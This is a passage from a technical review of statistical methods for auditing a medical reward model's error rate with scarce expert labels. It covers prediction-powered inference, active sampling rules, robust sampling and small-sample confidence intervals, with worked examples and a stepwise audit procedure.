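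Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which, like reward models, return numbers without written reasoning, with three language models that explain their verdicts. The comparison used 5,003 judgments that people had also made. When one of the decision models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% if the errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of this overlap may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters, which no judge could have known.

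Adding more AI judges has a limited effect too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, a task with 100 human labels per item. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the first five provided 90% of that. The result was also about two independent judges on a set of response pairs. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the correct answers were used to combine them.

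### The cost of estimating λ

The ceiling leaves out the noise that comes from estimating λ with the same expert labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated this cost exactly. If the verdicts followed a bell curve, tuned PPI would be more precise than expert labels alone only when

ρ > 1/√(n − 2).

*Cross-fitting*, a safer procedure, splits the labels into halves and uses the λ estimated from each half on the other. This keeps the estimate unbiased but raises the correlation threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is only 0.10 with 200 labels but 0.28 with 30.

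For yes-or-no verdicts the requirement can be stricter. Putting the two medical reward models into the paper's general formula for cross-fitting gives:

| Reward model | ρ² | Expert labels needed before PPI helps | 200 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 22 | 258 |
| Copying | 0.03 | 174 | 201 |

The original reward model loses little, with 258 instead of 267. For the copying model, estimating λ uses up almost all of the 3% saving. If the cheap labels are unrelated to the truth, cross-fitted PPI increases the variance by 2/(n − 2), which is 1% with 200 expert labels and 7% with 30.

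Without cross-fitting, the estimate is often slightly more accurate, but its reported interval can be too narrow. The standard formula treats the estimated λ as known, so the interval always shrinks, even when the cheap labels are uninformative. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time.

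Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, look for a better λ when labels are scarce. They point out that λ is the slope of a line fitted to the expert verdicts as a function of the cheap ones, and a slope fitted to a few points is unreliable. A standard remedy is *ridge regression*, which adds a positive number α to the denominator:

λ = Cov(e, d) / (Var(d) + α).

In the medical pool, an α of 0.04 would lower λ from 0.5 to 0.4. A larger α moves λ closer to zero, and the auditor can choose α by testing which value best predicts labels left out of the fit. Eyre and Madras also tried fitting an S-shaped curve instead of a line. This suits graded scores but has no advantage over a line when the cheap label is yes-or-no.

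They tested the methods on more than 50,000 chatbot answers that people had marked as refusals or not. For one chatbot, tuned PPI had up to 20% more average error than the human labels alone, while both new methods had about 10% less. For another chatbot, all three methods cut the error by roughly 30%. The cheap labels had half as much variance for the first chatbot, which the team suspects made λ harder to estimate. The new methods helped most with around 20 human labels. With more, ridge regression gave nearly the same results as tuned PPI.

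Low variance in the cheap labels is a likely problem in reward model audits, because a reward model trained on lay labels rarely disagrees with them. A sample of 20 expert labels on the copying model has a 36% chance of containing no disputed pairs, in which case the auditor cannot estimate λ from the data.

### When a judge is good enough

Arawjo simulated such corrections and used the results to write rules of thumb for evalstats, an open-source statistics package. By these rules, a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4. In simulations with ρ² that high, the correction was equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many human labels on average, and never less than about 1.4 times as many. If ρ² is below 0.2, the gain may be as small as 6%, which is too little to justify the trouble. The package doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at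 least 30.

By these rules, the copying model's lay labels are useless and the original model's, at 0.25, fall between the two thresholds. The upper threshold makes sense for someone deciding whether to build an AI judge, but it is too strict for labels the developer already has. In the medical example, those labels are worth 58 extra expert labels after allowing for the need to estimate λ, which would take a doctor nearly five hours at five minutes a pair. The upper threshold would also rule out every yes-or-no judge that is no more accurate than a reward model with a 20% error rate, because ρ² for such a judge cannot exceed 0.375.

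Arawjo also expresses the thresholds in terms of Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The upper threshold corresponds roughly to a κ of 0.61 and the lower to 0.41. In a pairwise audit, the relevant κ compares the doctors' and lay raters' verdicts on whether the reward model was wrong. It is 0.50 for the original pool and 0.13 for the copying pool. An auditor can easily make the mistake of calculating κ from which response each group chose. If the order of the responses is randomised, chance agreement on that choice is 50%, and κ is 0.68 for the original pool and 0.60 for the copying pool, which makes both look good.

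A small sample gives only a rough estimate of ρ². If the true correlation is 0.5, an estimate from 30 labels could easily fall between 0.2 and 0.7, so the estimate of ρ² could range from about 0.03 to 0.5. The auditor cannot tell from those labels whether the judge is nearly useless or very useful. With 200 labels, the range narrows to roughly 0.15 to 0.36.

Reported successes fit within these limits. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated what share of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human annotations alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50. The variance fell by 38%, making the estimate about as precise as one from 48 human annotations alone. With the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, the standard error was 3.86, equivalent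 to using about 40 human annotations.

The Sonnet verdicts cost $946, or about $50 for each annotation saved. Divekar found that 3,000 searches gave nearly the same precision as 60,000. At the same price per search, using 3,000 would reduce the cost to under $3 per annotation saved. A doctor's verdict would cost far more, so even a modest saving in annotations can be worthwhile.

In a separate test on a working search engine, combining 100 human labels with 8,400 AI verdicts identified the best of three versions, and a live experiment with customers confirmed the choice. The AI verdicts alone could not separate the versions because they overrated all three by similar amounts. Divekar does not report whether the 100 human labels alone would have identified the same version, so it is unclear how many human labels the AI verdicts saved.

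## Active selection of pairs to label

An auditor can also use cheap labels and other predictions to decide which pairs a doctor should label. In *active selection*, the auditor gives each pair its own chance of being labelled, based on a model's predictions, and may update those chances as the doctor's verdicts arrive. Neyman allocation is a coarser version that gives every pair in a stratum the same chance.

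### Why evaluation needs different labels from training

Active selection comes from *active learning*, in which developers choose the most useful labels for training a model. Kossen and colleagues adapted it to testing and explain why the same selection rules do not carry over. Popular rules for training favour items where more labels would teach the model something it has not yet learned, and avoid items whose labels would stay unpredictable however much data the developer collected. Those rules do not suit an evaluation because both kinds of uncertainty matter there.

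Suppose 500 of the medical pairs depend on a question that divides doctors evenly. Labels for these pairs are nearly useless for training, because each is equally likely to go either way. But the reward model will be wrong on about 250 of the pairs, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the pool's error rate. An auditor who skips them has to guess how much they add.

Bias also matters more in evaluation than in training, where a biased estimate of the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) can partly cancel another bias that training itself creates. There is no such bias to cancel when estimating a finished model's error rate. In a test on images of clothing, Kossen and colleagues found that a popular active-learning rule gave worse estimates than favouring images on which the classifier was uncertain.

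### The two best sampling rules

Let pᵢ be the *predicted error* for pair i, the estimated chance that doctors will find the reward model wrong on it. The best sampling rule depends on how the auditor uses the doctors' verdicts.

With plain inverse-probability weighting, and a separate sampling decision for each pair, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) Σ eᵢ²(1/πᵢ − 1).

Since eᵢ is 0 or 1, eᵢ² equals eᵢ, and its expected value is pᵢ. The auditor therefore has to make Σ pᵢ/πᵢ as small as possible while keeping the inclusion probabilities πᵢ at a total of 200. Raising πᵢ slightly lowers the sum at a rate of pᵢ/πᵢ². At the best allocation this rate is the same for every pair, so

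πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ.

This rule favours likely errors, even those that are almost certain. The plain estimate counts only errors that doctors have confirmed, so leaving a near-certain error unlabelled lowers the estimate as much as leaving a surprising one unlabelled.

The auditor can avoid this waste by starting from the prediction for every pair and using the doctors' verdicts only to correct it:

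estimate = (1/N) Σ [pᵢ + Iᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ],

where Iᵢ is 1 for a labelled pair and 0 otherwise. The weights now apply to eᵢ − pᵢ, whose expected square is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

By the same argument as before,

πᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

This rule favours uncertain pairs. The table compares how often each rule samples three kinds of pairs, relative to a pair with a predicted error of 0.5. It includes two other rules from published methods.

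| Chance proportional to | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p (best for plain weighting) | 0.32 | 1 | 1.38 |
| √(p(1 − p)) (best after subtracting p) | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| p | 0.10 | 1 | 1.90 |
| The smaller of p and 1 − p | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

In the medical pool, suppose the auditor correctly predicts an error rate of 60% for disputed pairs and 10% for agreed ones. With 200 labels, the results are:

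| Chance proportional to | Estimate | Disputed pairs labelled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Plain weighting | 40 | ±5.5 points |
| p | Plain weighting | 120 | ±5.5 points |
| √p | Plain weighting | 76 | ±4.9 points |
| Uniform | Prediction subtracted | 40 | ±4.8 points |
| √(p(1 − p)) | Prediction subtracted | 58 | ±4.7 points |

The last row is the Neyman allocation again, because √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of errors in each group. Most of the improvement comes from subtracting the prediction, and active selection adds little when there are only two levels of predicted error.

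Sampling in proportion to p is no better than uniform sampling here. It makes the terms pᵢ/πᵢ equal but leaves their sum unchanged. Sampling in proportion to the loss would be ideal if the auditor knew every loss in advance, but pairs with a prediction of 10% include some with a loss of 1 and others with a loss of 0. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues make the same point for losses in general and recommend sampling in proportion to the root-mean-square loss, which is √p for a right-or-wrong outcome.

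### Active testing

The method that Kossen and colleagues call *active testing* uses plain weighting and works one label at a time:

1. Train a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict the correct label for each item.
2. Use the surrogate's predictions to calculate the tested model's expected loss on every unlabelled item.
3. Draw one item with probability proportional to its expected loss, keeping a minimum chance for every item.
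4. Obtain the expert label, and record the loss and its weight.
5. Retrain the surrogate if that is affordable, and return to step 2.

The final estimate is LURE, the weighted average that corrects for changing probabilities. For a reward model, the surrogate could be an AI judge that gives the probability that a doctor would prefer each response.

All the team's large tests used image classifiers. On the easier datasets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, about half. An audit that estimates an error rate would probably save less. Most of the tests estimated a graded loss, which can be very large for a confident mistake, so choosing which examples to label helps more. The team reports similar savings for plain accuracy on one dataset, but it measured the median squared error, which can stay low even when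 a few audits are badly wrong.

The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. In a test with only 250 training images, selecting images by a neural network's own uncertainty worked worse than uniform sampling. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate, probably because it made different mistakes from the network. On a larger dataset, five small networks together were a better surrogate than one larger network. In an audit, an AI judge built on the same base model as the reward model may share its mistakes, which is another reason to avoid using one.

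### Active surrogate estimators

Kossen and colleagues later proposed the *active surrogate estimator*, a biased alternative to LURE that uses no weights. It retrains the surrogate as labels arrive and averages the surrogate's predicted loss over the whole pool. For a reward model's error rate, this is the average of p.

Because the labels serve only to improve the surrogate, the auditor can always label the item with the highest score instead of drawing at random. The score, called *expected weighted disagreement*, is high when more data could reduce the surrogate's uncertainty about an item and the item matters to the final loss. In a test on handwritten digits, where the model being evaluated had never seen a 7, this method selected mostly 7s at first and then other digits. Sampling by expected loss kept selecting 7s almost exclusively, and the surrogate stopped improving on the other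 digits. With regular retraining, the method had a lower mean squared error than both active testing and uniform sampling.

But any average error in the surrogate's predictions carries over directly into the estimate. If a surrogate predicted 5% errors on the agreed medical pairs instead of 10%, the estimate would be 16% instead of 20%, and no weighting would correct it. Kossen and colleagues divide the method's error into parts due to the finite pool, the type of surrogate and its imperfect training. After one label in the digits test, they found that the first two were less than 0.04% of the total, so almost all of the error came from imperfect training.

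### Scaling to language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, avoid most of this computation by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt and using it as the surrogate without further training. The surrogate can be smaller than the model under test. They can also choose items using only the surrogate's uncertainty, so the model under test has to answer only the selected items.

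They evaluated versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive. With budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in error compared with uniform sampling was 32%. If that figure refers to squared error, their main measure, active testing needs about a third fewer labels to reach the same error. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for the 70-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, active testing usually helped, but not for the 70-billion-parameter model when its prompt included examples. Active surrogate estimators mostly did much worse with these crude surrogates, because the surrogate's errors affect their estimates directly.

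On the film reviews, active testing did badly when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the test of a 70-billion-parameter model. Of the 45 sentences on which the tested model had the highest losses, 75% had the wrong reference label. The surrogate had been confident about many of these mislabelled sentences, so they had little chance of selection and a large weight if selected. Removing the sentences with high losses fixed the problem. In an audit, a second doctor should therefore check any surprising verdict that has a large weight. To avoid introducing a new bias, the auditor should set the rule for these checks in advance and apply it to verdicts in both directions.

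### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, subtract the prediction first. For a yes-or-no outcome, their method has four steps:

1. Compute p for every item and round it to a yes-or-no prediction.
2. Set the item's uncertainty to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty.
3. Scale these uncertainties so that the sampling chances add up to the budget, and mix in some uniform sampling.
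4. Make a separate random decision about each item, obtain the chosen labels, and correct the average prediction with the weighted differences between labels and predictions.

If every pair has the same chance of being labeled, this is the original PPI estimate. Zrnic and Candès show that the ideal chance is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For a rounded prediction, that square root is √min(p, 1 − p). Their practical rule leaves out the square root, so it concentrates the labels more than the ideal chances would. Because each pair is selected separately, the number of labels matches the budget only on average. In the medical pool, an auditor aiming for 200 labels could easily end up with 175 or 225.

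They tested the method on opinion surveys, census records and proteins:

| Quantity estimated | Labels saved compared with uniform PPI | Labels saved compared with labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | about 25% | over 85% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | about 25% | over 70% |
| Link between age and income | over 60% | about 80% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | 20–25% | over 75% |

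The right-hand column shows the combined benefit of predictions and active selection. For Biden's approval, predictions alone would have cut 100 labels to about 20, and active selection would have cut that to about 15. The census result is less relevant to an error rate because it concerns a regression coefficient, which some people's incomes affect much more than others'.

These gains require a decent predictor. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten responses and left it fixed, active selection did worse than uniform PPI. When they updated the model after every 100 new responses, active selection saved about 30% to 35% of the labels. A medical auditor with 200 labels could make only one such update before using them all.

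### Prediction-powered active testing

*Prediction-powered active testing*, by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, combines LURE with a PPI correction. As before, dᵢ is 1 for a disputed pair and 0 otherwise, and D is its average over the pool. Before each draw, the auditor uses a surrogate to predict the size of the corrected error,

eᵢ − λ(dᵢ − D),

and samples in proportion to its root mean square. After the last draw, the auditor applies the LURE weights to the corrected errors. As in ordinary PPI, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

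In the medical pool, with accurate predictions, λ = 0.5 gives ±4.7 points, while λ = 1 gives ±5.5 points, which is no better than a uniform sample. The team suggests fixing λ at 1 for a very good judge and at 0.5 otherwise, or estimating it from the labels. In the experiments, they started the estimate at 0.5 and updated it after every 100 labels. Estimating λ introduces a small bias that fades as labels accumulate.

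The team tested budgets of up to 500 labels on four tables of numerical data and two image collections. The method had a lower median squared error than uniform sampling, active testing and active surrogate estimators in nearly every comparison. The exceptions were some very small budgets, where the biased surrogate estimator could do better, and one image collection, where λ = 1 only matched uniform sampling. The paper plots these results but gives no overall percentage of labels saved. Combining the new sampling rule with the old estimate, or the old rule with the new estimate, lost much of the benefit.

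### Confident mistakes

All the weighted methods share a weakness when the predictor is confident and wrong. The auditor rarely samples the pairs the predictor gets wrong, and the few it does sample carry very large weights.

Suppose an AI judge shares the lay raters' blind spots and predicts a 0.1% chance of error on every agreed medical pair, when the true rate is 10%. Its 60% prediction for disputed pairs is right. With the prediction subtracted, 200 labels give these results:

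| Chance proportional to | Agreed pairs labelled | 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| min(p, 1 − p) | 2 | ±35 points |
| √(p(1 − p)) | 41 | ±7.8 points |
| Half min(p, 1 − p), half uniform | 81 | ±5.7 points |
| Uniform | 160 | ±4.8 points |

In the first row, each of the two labelled agreed pairs represents about 4,000 pairs, so a single error adds 40 points to the estimate. In about four audits out of five, the doctors find no error in those two pairs. The auditor then reports roughly 12% ± 1.4 points, the same wrong answer as if no agreed pairs had been labelled. The narrow interval makes this estimate look reliable, whereas a wide one would reveal the problem.

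Kossen and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers. A classifier's own predictions underestimated its loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude. An ensemble of surrogate models detected most of these mistakes. However, adding AI judges may not help if they make the same mistakes as the reward model.

### Robust sampling

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, replace the fixed amount of uniform mixing with one that depends on the quality of the predictions. The auditor first labels a *burn-in* sample and uses it to estimate how large the prediction errors are across the pool. The method then considers a range of rules between active and uniform sampling and picks the one with the smallest estimated variance. The recommended range is

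πᵢ proportional to (active chance)^(1 − ρ) × (uniform chance)^ρ,

where ρ = 0 gives active sampling and ρ = 1 gives uniform sampling. Halfway along, at ρ = 0.5, the chance is proportional to the square root of the active chance. This turns min(p, 1 − p) into √min(p, 1 − p), the ideal rule for a rounded prediction.

The estimated errors can also be wrong. If the auditor used them to set the active chances, ρ = 0 will always look best when judged by those same estimates. Li and colleagues therefore choose the ρ that performs best in the worst case, allowing the true squared errors to differ from the estimates by a limited total amount. They set this limit by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out labels.

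A simulation with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels used a predictor that underestimated its errors in one region and overestimated them elsewhere. Active sampling was as precise as uniform sampling with 1,213 labels, a loss of 13%. Robust sampling was as precise as uniform sampling with 1,491 labels, a gain of 6.5%. On the election survey, active sampling with a poorly trained model did worse than uniform sampling, and the robust version did better than both.

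Their tests with GPT-4o are closer to an audit with an AI judge. The model labelled the political leaning of news articles, the politeness of online requests and whether headlines contained misinformation, and gave a confidence level with its labels. Sampling by this confidence often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident, while robust sampling was almost never worse than uniform sampling.

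The paper describes robust sampling as never worse than uniform sampling, but the proof is for large samples and assumes the auditor can estimate the prediction errors accurately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor limit on those errors can push the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it. The burn-in labels also come out of the budget. With 200 labels, a burn-in of 50 would contain only about four errors on agreed pairs.

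### OPAL

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) introduces a method that learns the sampling rule. OPAL fits a smooth curve that converts each item's uncertainty score into a probability of being labelled, and chooses the curve with the smallest estimated variance for the given budget. Choosing each item's probability freely would give the square-root rule, but one bad uncertainty score could then produce an extreme weight. A smooth curve averages over items with similar scores. It can also level off at very low scores, so the auditor does not have to choose a fixed amount of uniform sampling to mix in.

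OPAL can also estimate quantities other than a single average. Ma and Candès applied it to chest X-rays to estimate an odds ratio comparing how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below age 40. Without predictions, matching OPAL's precision would take nearly three times as many labels. OPAL was also more precise than both uniform PPI and the original active method. Active selection accounts for only part of the nearly threefold reduction in labels, because a good pre-trained X-ray model also contributed. The label budgets covered 10% to 20% of the available images, compared with 2% of the pairs in the medical audit.

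A smooth curve cannot correct the AI judge's scores in the example above. All the agreed pairs have the same low score, and OPAL can detect that this score is misleading only if experts label some such pairs.

### Paying for cheap labels

The lay labels in the medical example are already paid for. An auditor who still has to buy cheap labels has less money left to pay doctors. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) covers how to divide one budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one.

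Suppose the auditor can collect as many pairs as needed. Every pair gets a cheap label at price c, and a random share π of them also get a doctor's verdict at price C. Let V be the variance of the reward model's errors, and m the average squared error that remains after using the cheap label to predict them. For a fixed budget, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

(c + πC) × (V − m + m/π),

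which is smallest when

π = √((c/C) × m/(V − m)).

In the medical pool, V is 0.16 and m is 0.12. If a cheap label costs a thousandth of a doctor's verdict, the auditor should send about 5.5% of pairs to the doctors. This costs 22% less than using doctors alone for the same precision. If π varies between pairs, each pair's expected squared error replaces m under the square root, which gives the square-root rule again.

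Three conditions decide how much the auditor saves:

- **The price gap.** In the medical pool, buying lay labels pays only if each costs less than about 7% of a doctor's verdict. An AI judge would usually meet that condition, but a paid lay rater might not.
- **The cheap rater's accuracy.** If the cheap label leaves m almost as large as V, even a very low price brings little benefit.
- **Differences in difficulty that the auditor can predict.** With only the two medical groups, varying π saves a further 5%. If all the reward model's errors fell in a recognisable 40% of pairs, on which it was wrong half the time, varying π would save nearly 60%. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues also report that their policies help most when examples vary widely in difficulty.

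### A procedure for 200 labels

The experiments on active testing, active statistical inference, robust sampling and OPAL used images, tables, surveys, proteins, medical scans and text classification. None audited a reward model or used human preferences between responses. In the closest evidence from preference data, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that allocating labels by an AI judge's predicted spread made little difference compared with proportional allocation. An auditor with 200 labels should therefore expect active selection to improve the estimate only modestly, and should guard against it making the estimate much worse.

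The following procedure divides the pairs into a few groups and labels a fixed number from each. Setting a separate selection probability for each pair, or updating the selection during the audit, adds complications that are rarely worthwhile with only 200 labels. The procedure assumes that the auditor has lay labels and an AI judge's verdict for every medical pair, and that an earlier audit gives a rough error rate for each combination of lay label and verdict.

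1. **Fix the target and the predictor.** Write down which error rate the audit will estimate. Finish any changes to the AI judge's instructions before the doctors start, and do not use their new verdicts to adjust it.
2. **Group the pairs by predicted error.** Use about four groups. If there are no earlier expert labels to support the predictions, give each group labels in proportion to its size and go to step 5.
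3. **Calculate the active allocation.** Multiply each group's size by √(p(1 − p)) and divide the 200 labels in the same proportions. Treat any predicted error below 5% as 5%, and any above 95% as 95%.
4. **Average it with the proportional allocation.** This protects the groups that look safe.

| Who disagrees with the reward model | Pairs | Predicted error | Proportional | Active | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
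| Lay rater and AI judge | 1,200 | 80% | 24 | 33 | 29 |
| Lay rater only | 800 | 30% | 16 | 26 | 21 |
| AI judge only | 1,000 | 45% | 20 | 35 | 27 |
| Neither | 7,000 | 5% | 140 | 106 | 123 |
| 95% interval | | | ±4.2 points | ±4.0 points | ±4.0 points |

5. **Draw the pairs at random within each group.** Record the inclusion probabilities, which here range from 123/7,000 (1.8%) to 27/1,000 (2.7%). No verdict then counts for much more than another. If the true error rate in the last group were 15% instead of 5%, the averaged allocation would still give ±5.3 points, about the same as the proportional one.
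6. **Collect the verdicts blind.** Shuffle the pairs and the order of the two responses, and hide the reward model's scores, the cheap labels and the groups from the doctors. Send every skipped pair to a second doctor.
7. **Weight the groups by their shares of the pool.** If the doctors find 23, 6, 12 and 6 errors in the four groups, the estimate is

0.12 × 23/29 + 0.08 × 6/21 + 0.10 × 12/27 + 0.70 × 6/123 = 19.7%.

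8. **Calculate the interval from the observed error rates.** The stratified variance formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval from 15.7% to 23.7%. Report the number of labels and errors in each group as well, so that readers can see how much of the estimate depends on the six errors in the last one.

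## How many labels to buy, and intervals that hold for small samples

When doctors find no errors in a stratum, the stratified variance formula assigns it zero variance. Suppose the doctors read 160 disputed and 40 agreed medical pairs, and find 96 errors in the disputed pairs and none in the agreed ones. The estimate for the whole pool is 12%, with a 95% interval from 10.5% to 13.5%. But 40 labels are too few to show that the reward model is right on all 8,000 agreed pairs.

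If the true error rate on agreed pairs is b, the chance of finding no errors in 40 labels is (1 − b)⁴⁰. This chance falls to 5% at

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%,

which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. Agreed pairs make up 80% of the pool, so errors on them could still add 5.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. A common shortcut, the *rule of three*, puts the bound at 3/n, or 7.5% here.

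The reward model is wrong on 10% of agreed pairs in the medical pool, so only 1.5% of audits with 40 labels would find no errors. If the error rate were 5%, 13% of audits would find none.

The usual interval is also unreliable when the doctors find a few errors. With 40 labels and a true error rate of 10%, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in about 91% of audits. Nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low, so they make the reward model look better than it is.

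### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The usual interval calculates the spread from the observed error rate p̂. The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, considers every possible true rate p and uses the spread that p would produce. It keeps each p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The *exact interval*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, replaces the normal approximation with binomial probabilities. It excludes a rate only if that rate gives less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. Its coverage is at least 95% at every sample size but usually higher, so the interval is usually wider than 95% coverage requires.

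A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each error rate was before the audit. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, then after x errors in n labels the error rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Method | 0 errors in 40 | 2 errors in 40 | 40 errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
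| Usual (normal) | 0% to 0% | −1.8% to 11.8% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 15.0% to 26.1% |
| Exact | 0% to 8.8% | 0.6% to 16.9% | 14.7% to 26.2% |
| Bayesian | 0.1% to 8.6% | 1.5% to 16.5% | 15.1% to 26.1% |

The upper ends in the "0 errors" column are above 7.2% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For a uniform sample of 200, the methods differ by less than a percentage point, so the choice of method matters mostly for strata and topics with a few dozen labels.

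Each of these intervals covers a single rate, but a stratified audit combines several. One way to get an interval for the combined rate is to draw thousands of plausible error rates from each stratum's Beta distribution, average them across strata using each stratum's share of the pool as its weight, and take the middle 95% of the results. For the audit that found no errors in 40 agreed pairs, this gives 11.2% to 19.0%. If the true error rate on agreed pairs were 5%, the pool's error rate would be 16%, which is inside this interval but outside the usual one of 10.5% to 13.5%.

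### What simulations say about the intervals

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to justify a normal approximation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 test results for each, at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. The interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. The *bootstrap*, which estimates the spread by resampling the observed data, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even in small samples, and they recommend either.

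The main simulation favoured the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies were drawn from the same flat distribution that the interval used as its prior. In further tests with other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally no worse than the usual interval's. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well in large samples, but argue that nobody can say in advance how large is large enough, and that the better intervals are just as easy to compute.

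Arawjo reached similar conclusions when choosing the default methods for evalstats. The package uses the Wilson interval for a single error rate and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two models tested on the same items. The Bonett–Price interval adds two imaginary items, one that only the first model gets right and one that only the second gets right, and then applies the usual formula. In the simulations, it had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired comparisons.

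Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100. In one demonstration with 20 test items, 95% bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference only 88% of the time, and a variant meant to improve on them did so only 82% of the time. The package requires at least 15 human labels to correct an AI judge, and at least 15 items for any other test. Arawjo describes this minimum as only loosely based on the simulations, so 15 labels may not be enough for a useful estimate.

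Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can also be misleading when the sample contains no errors. If the judge's cheap labels match the doctors' verdicts on every sampled pair, the original PPI correction is zero and appears to have no uncertainty, even though a judge that is wrong on 3% of pairs has a 40% chance of matching the doctors on all of 30 sampled pairs. Arawjo suggests adding and disclosing two imaginary labelled pairs, one where the judge flags an error that isn't there and one where it misses a real error. At the time of writing, evalstats did not add these pairs automatically.

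### Pairs that share a prompt or a doctor

All these intervals assume that each label provides independent information. Suppose the auditor instead picks 50 medical questions at random and sends the doctors four pairs of responses to each. A reward model that misjudges one pair about a drug will often misjudge the other three. If m pairs share each prompt and their errors have a correlation of r, the variance grows by the *design effect*,

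1 + (m − 1) × r = 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9.

The 200 labels then give about as much precision as 200/1.9 ≈ 105 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±5.5 to ±7.6 points. With a correlation of 1, they would give only as much as 50 independent labels, one for each prompt.

The simplest remedy is to sample pairs rather than prompts. If the pool has 2,500 prompts with four pairs each, a uniform sample of 200 pairs will include only about six cases where two pairs share a prompt. The ordinary formula is then correct for the error rate on that fixed pool.

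If the sample does contain clusters, the auditor can calculate a *clustered standard error*. Its square is the ordinary squared standard error plus

(1/n²) Σ (eᵢ − ē)(eⱼ − ē),

where ē is the observed error rate and the sum runs over every ordered couple of different pairs that share a prompt. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that estimated how much accuracy varied between clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

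Labels from the same doctor also form clusters. If four doctors each read 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.02 between errors recorded by the same doctor gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so 200 labels carry about as much information as 101 independent ones. This correction is needed if the result is supposed to hold for doctors in general, but the ordinary formula applies if the audit treats these four doctors' verdicts as its standard.

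The effect shows up in real ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models using a dataset in which the same people rated comments in batches of 20. Detecting the better model by its accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored who had rated what, but 2,500 when it kept batches and raters together. An auditor should therefore spread the pairs over as many doctors as is practical and record who judged each one.

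### One doctor per pair, or several

With 200 labels to spend, the auditor can have one doctor read each of 200 pairs or have two doctors read each of 100. Let θᵢ be the share of all qualified doctors who would find the reward model wrong on pair i, and suppose the audit is meant to estimate the average of θᵢ over the pool. Two quantities determine the precision:

- U, the variance of θᵢ from one pair to another
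- W, the average of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ), which measures how much doctors differ on the same pair

If k randomly chosen doctors read each of n pairs,

variance = U/n + W/(nk).

For a fixed number of labels L = nk, this becomes

variance = (kU + W)/L,

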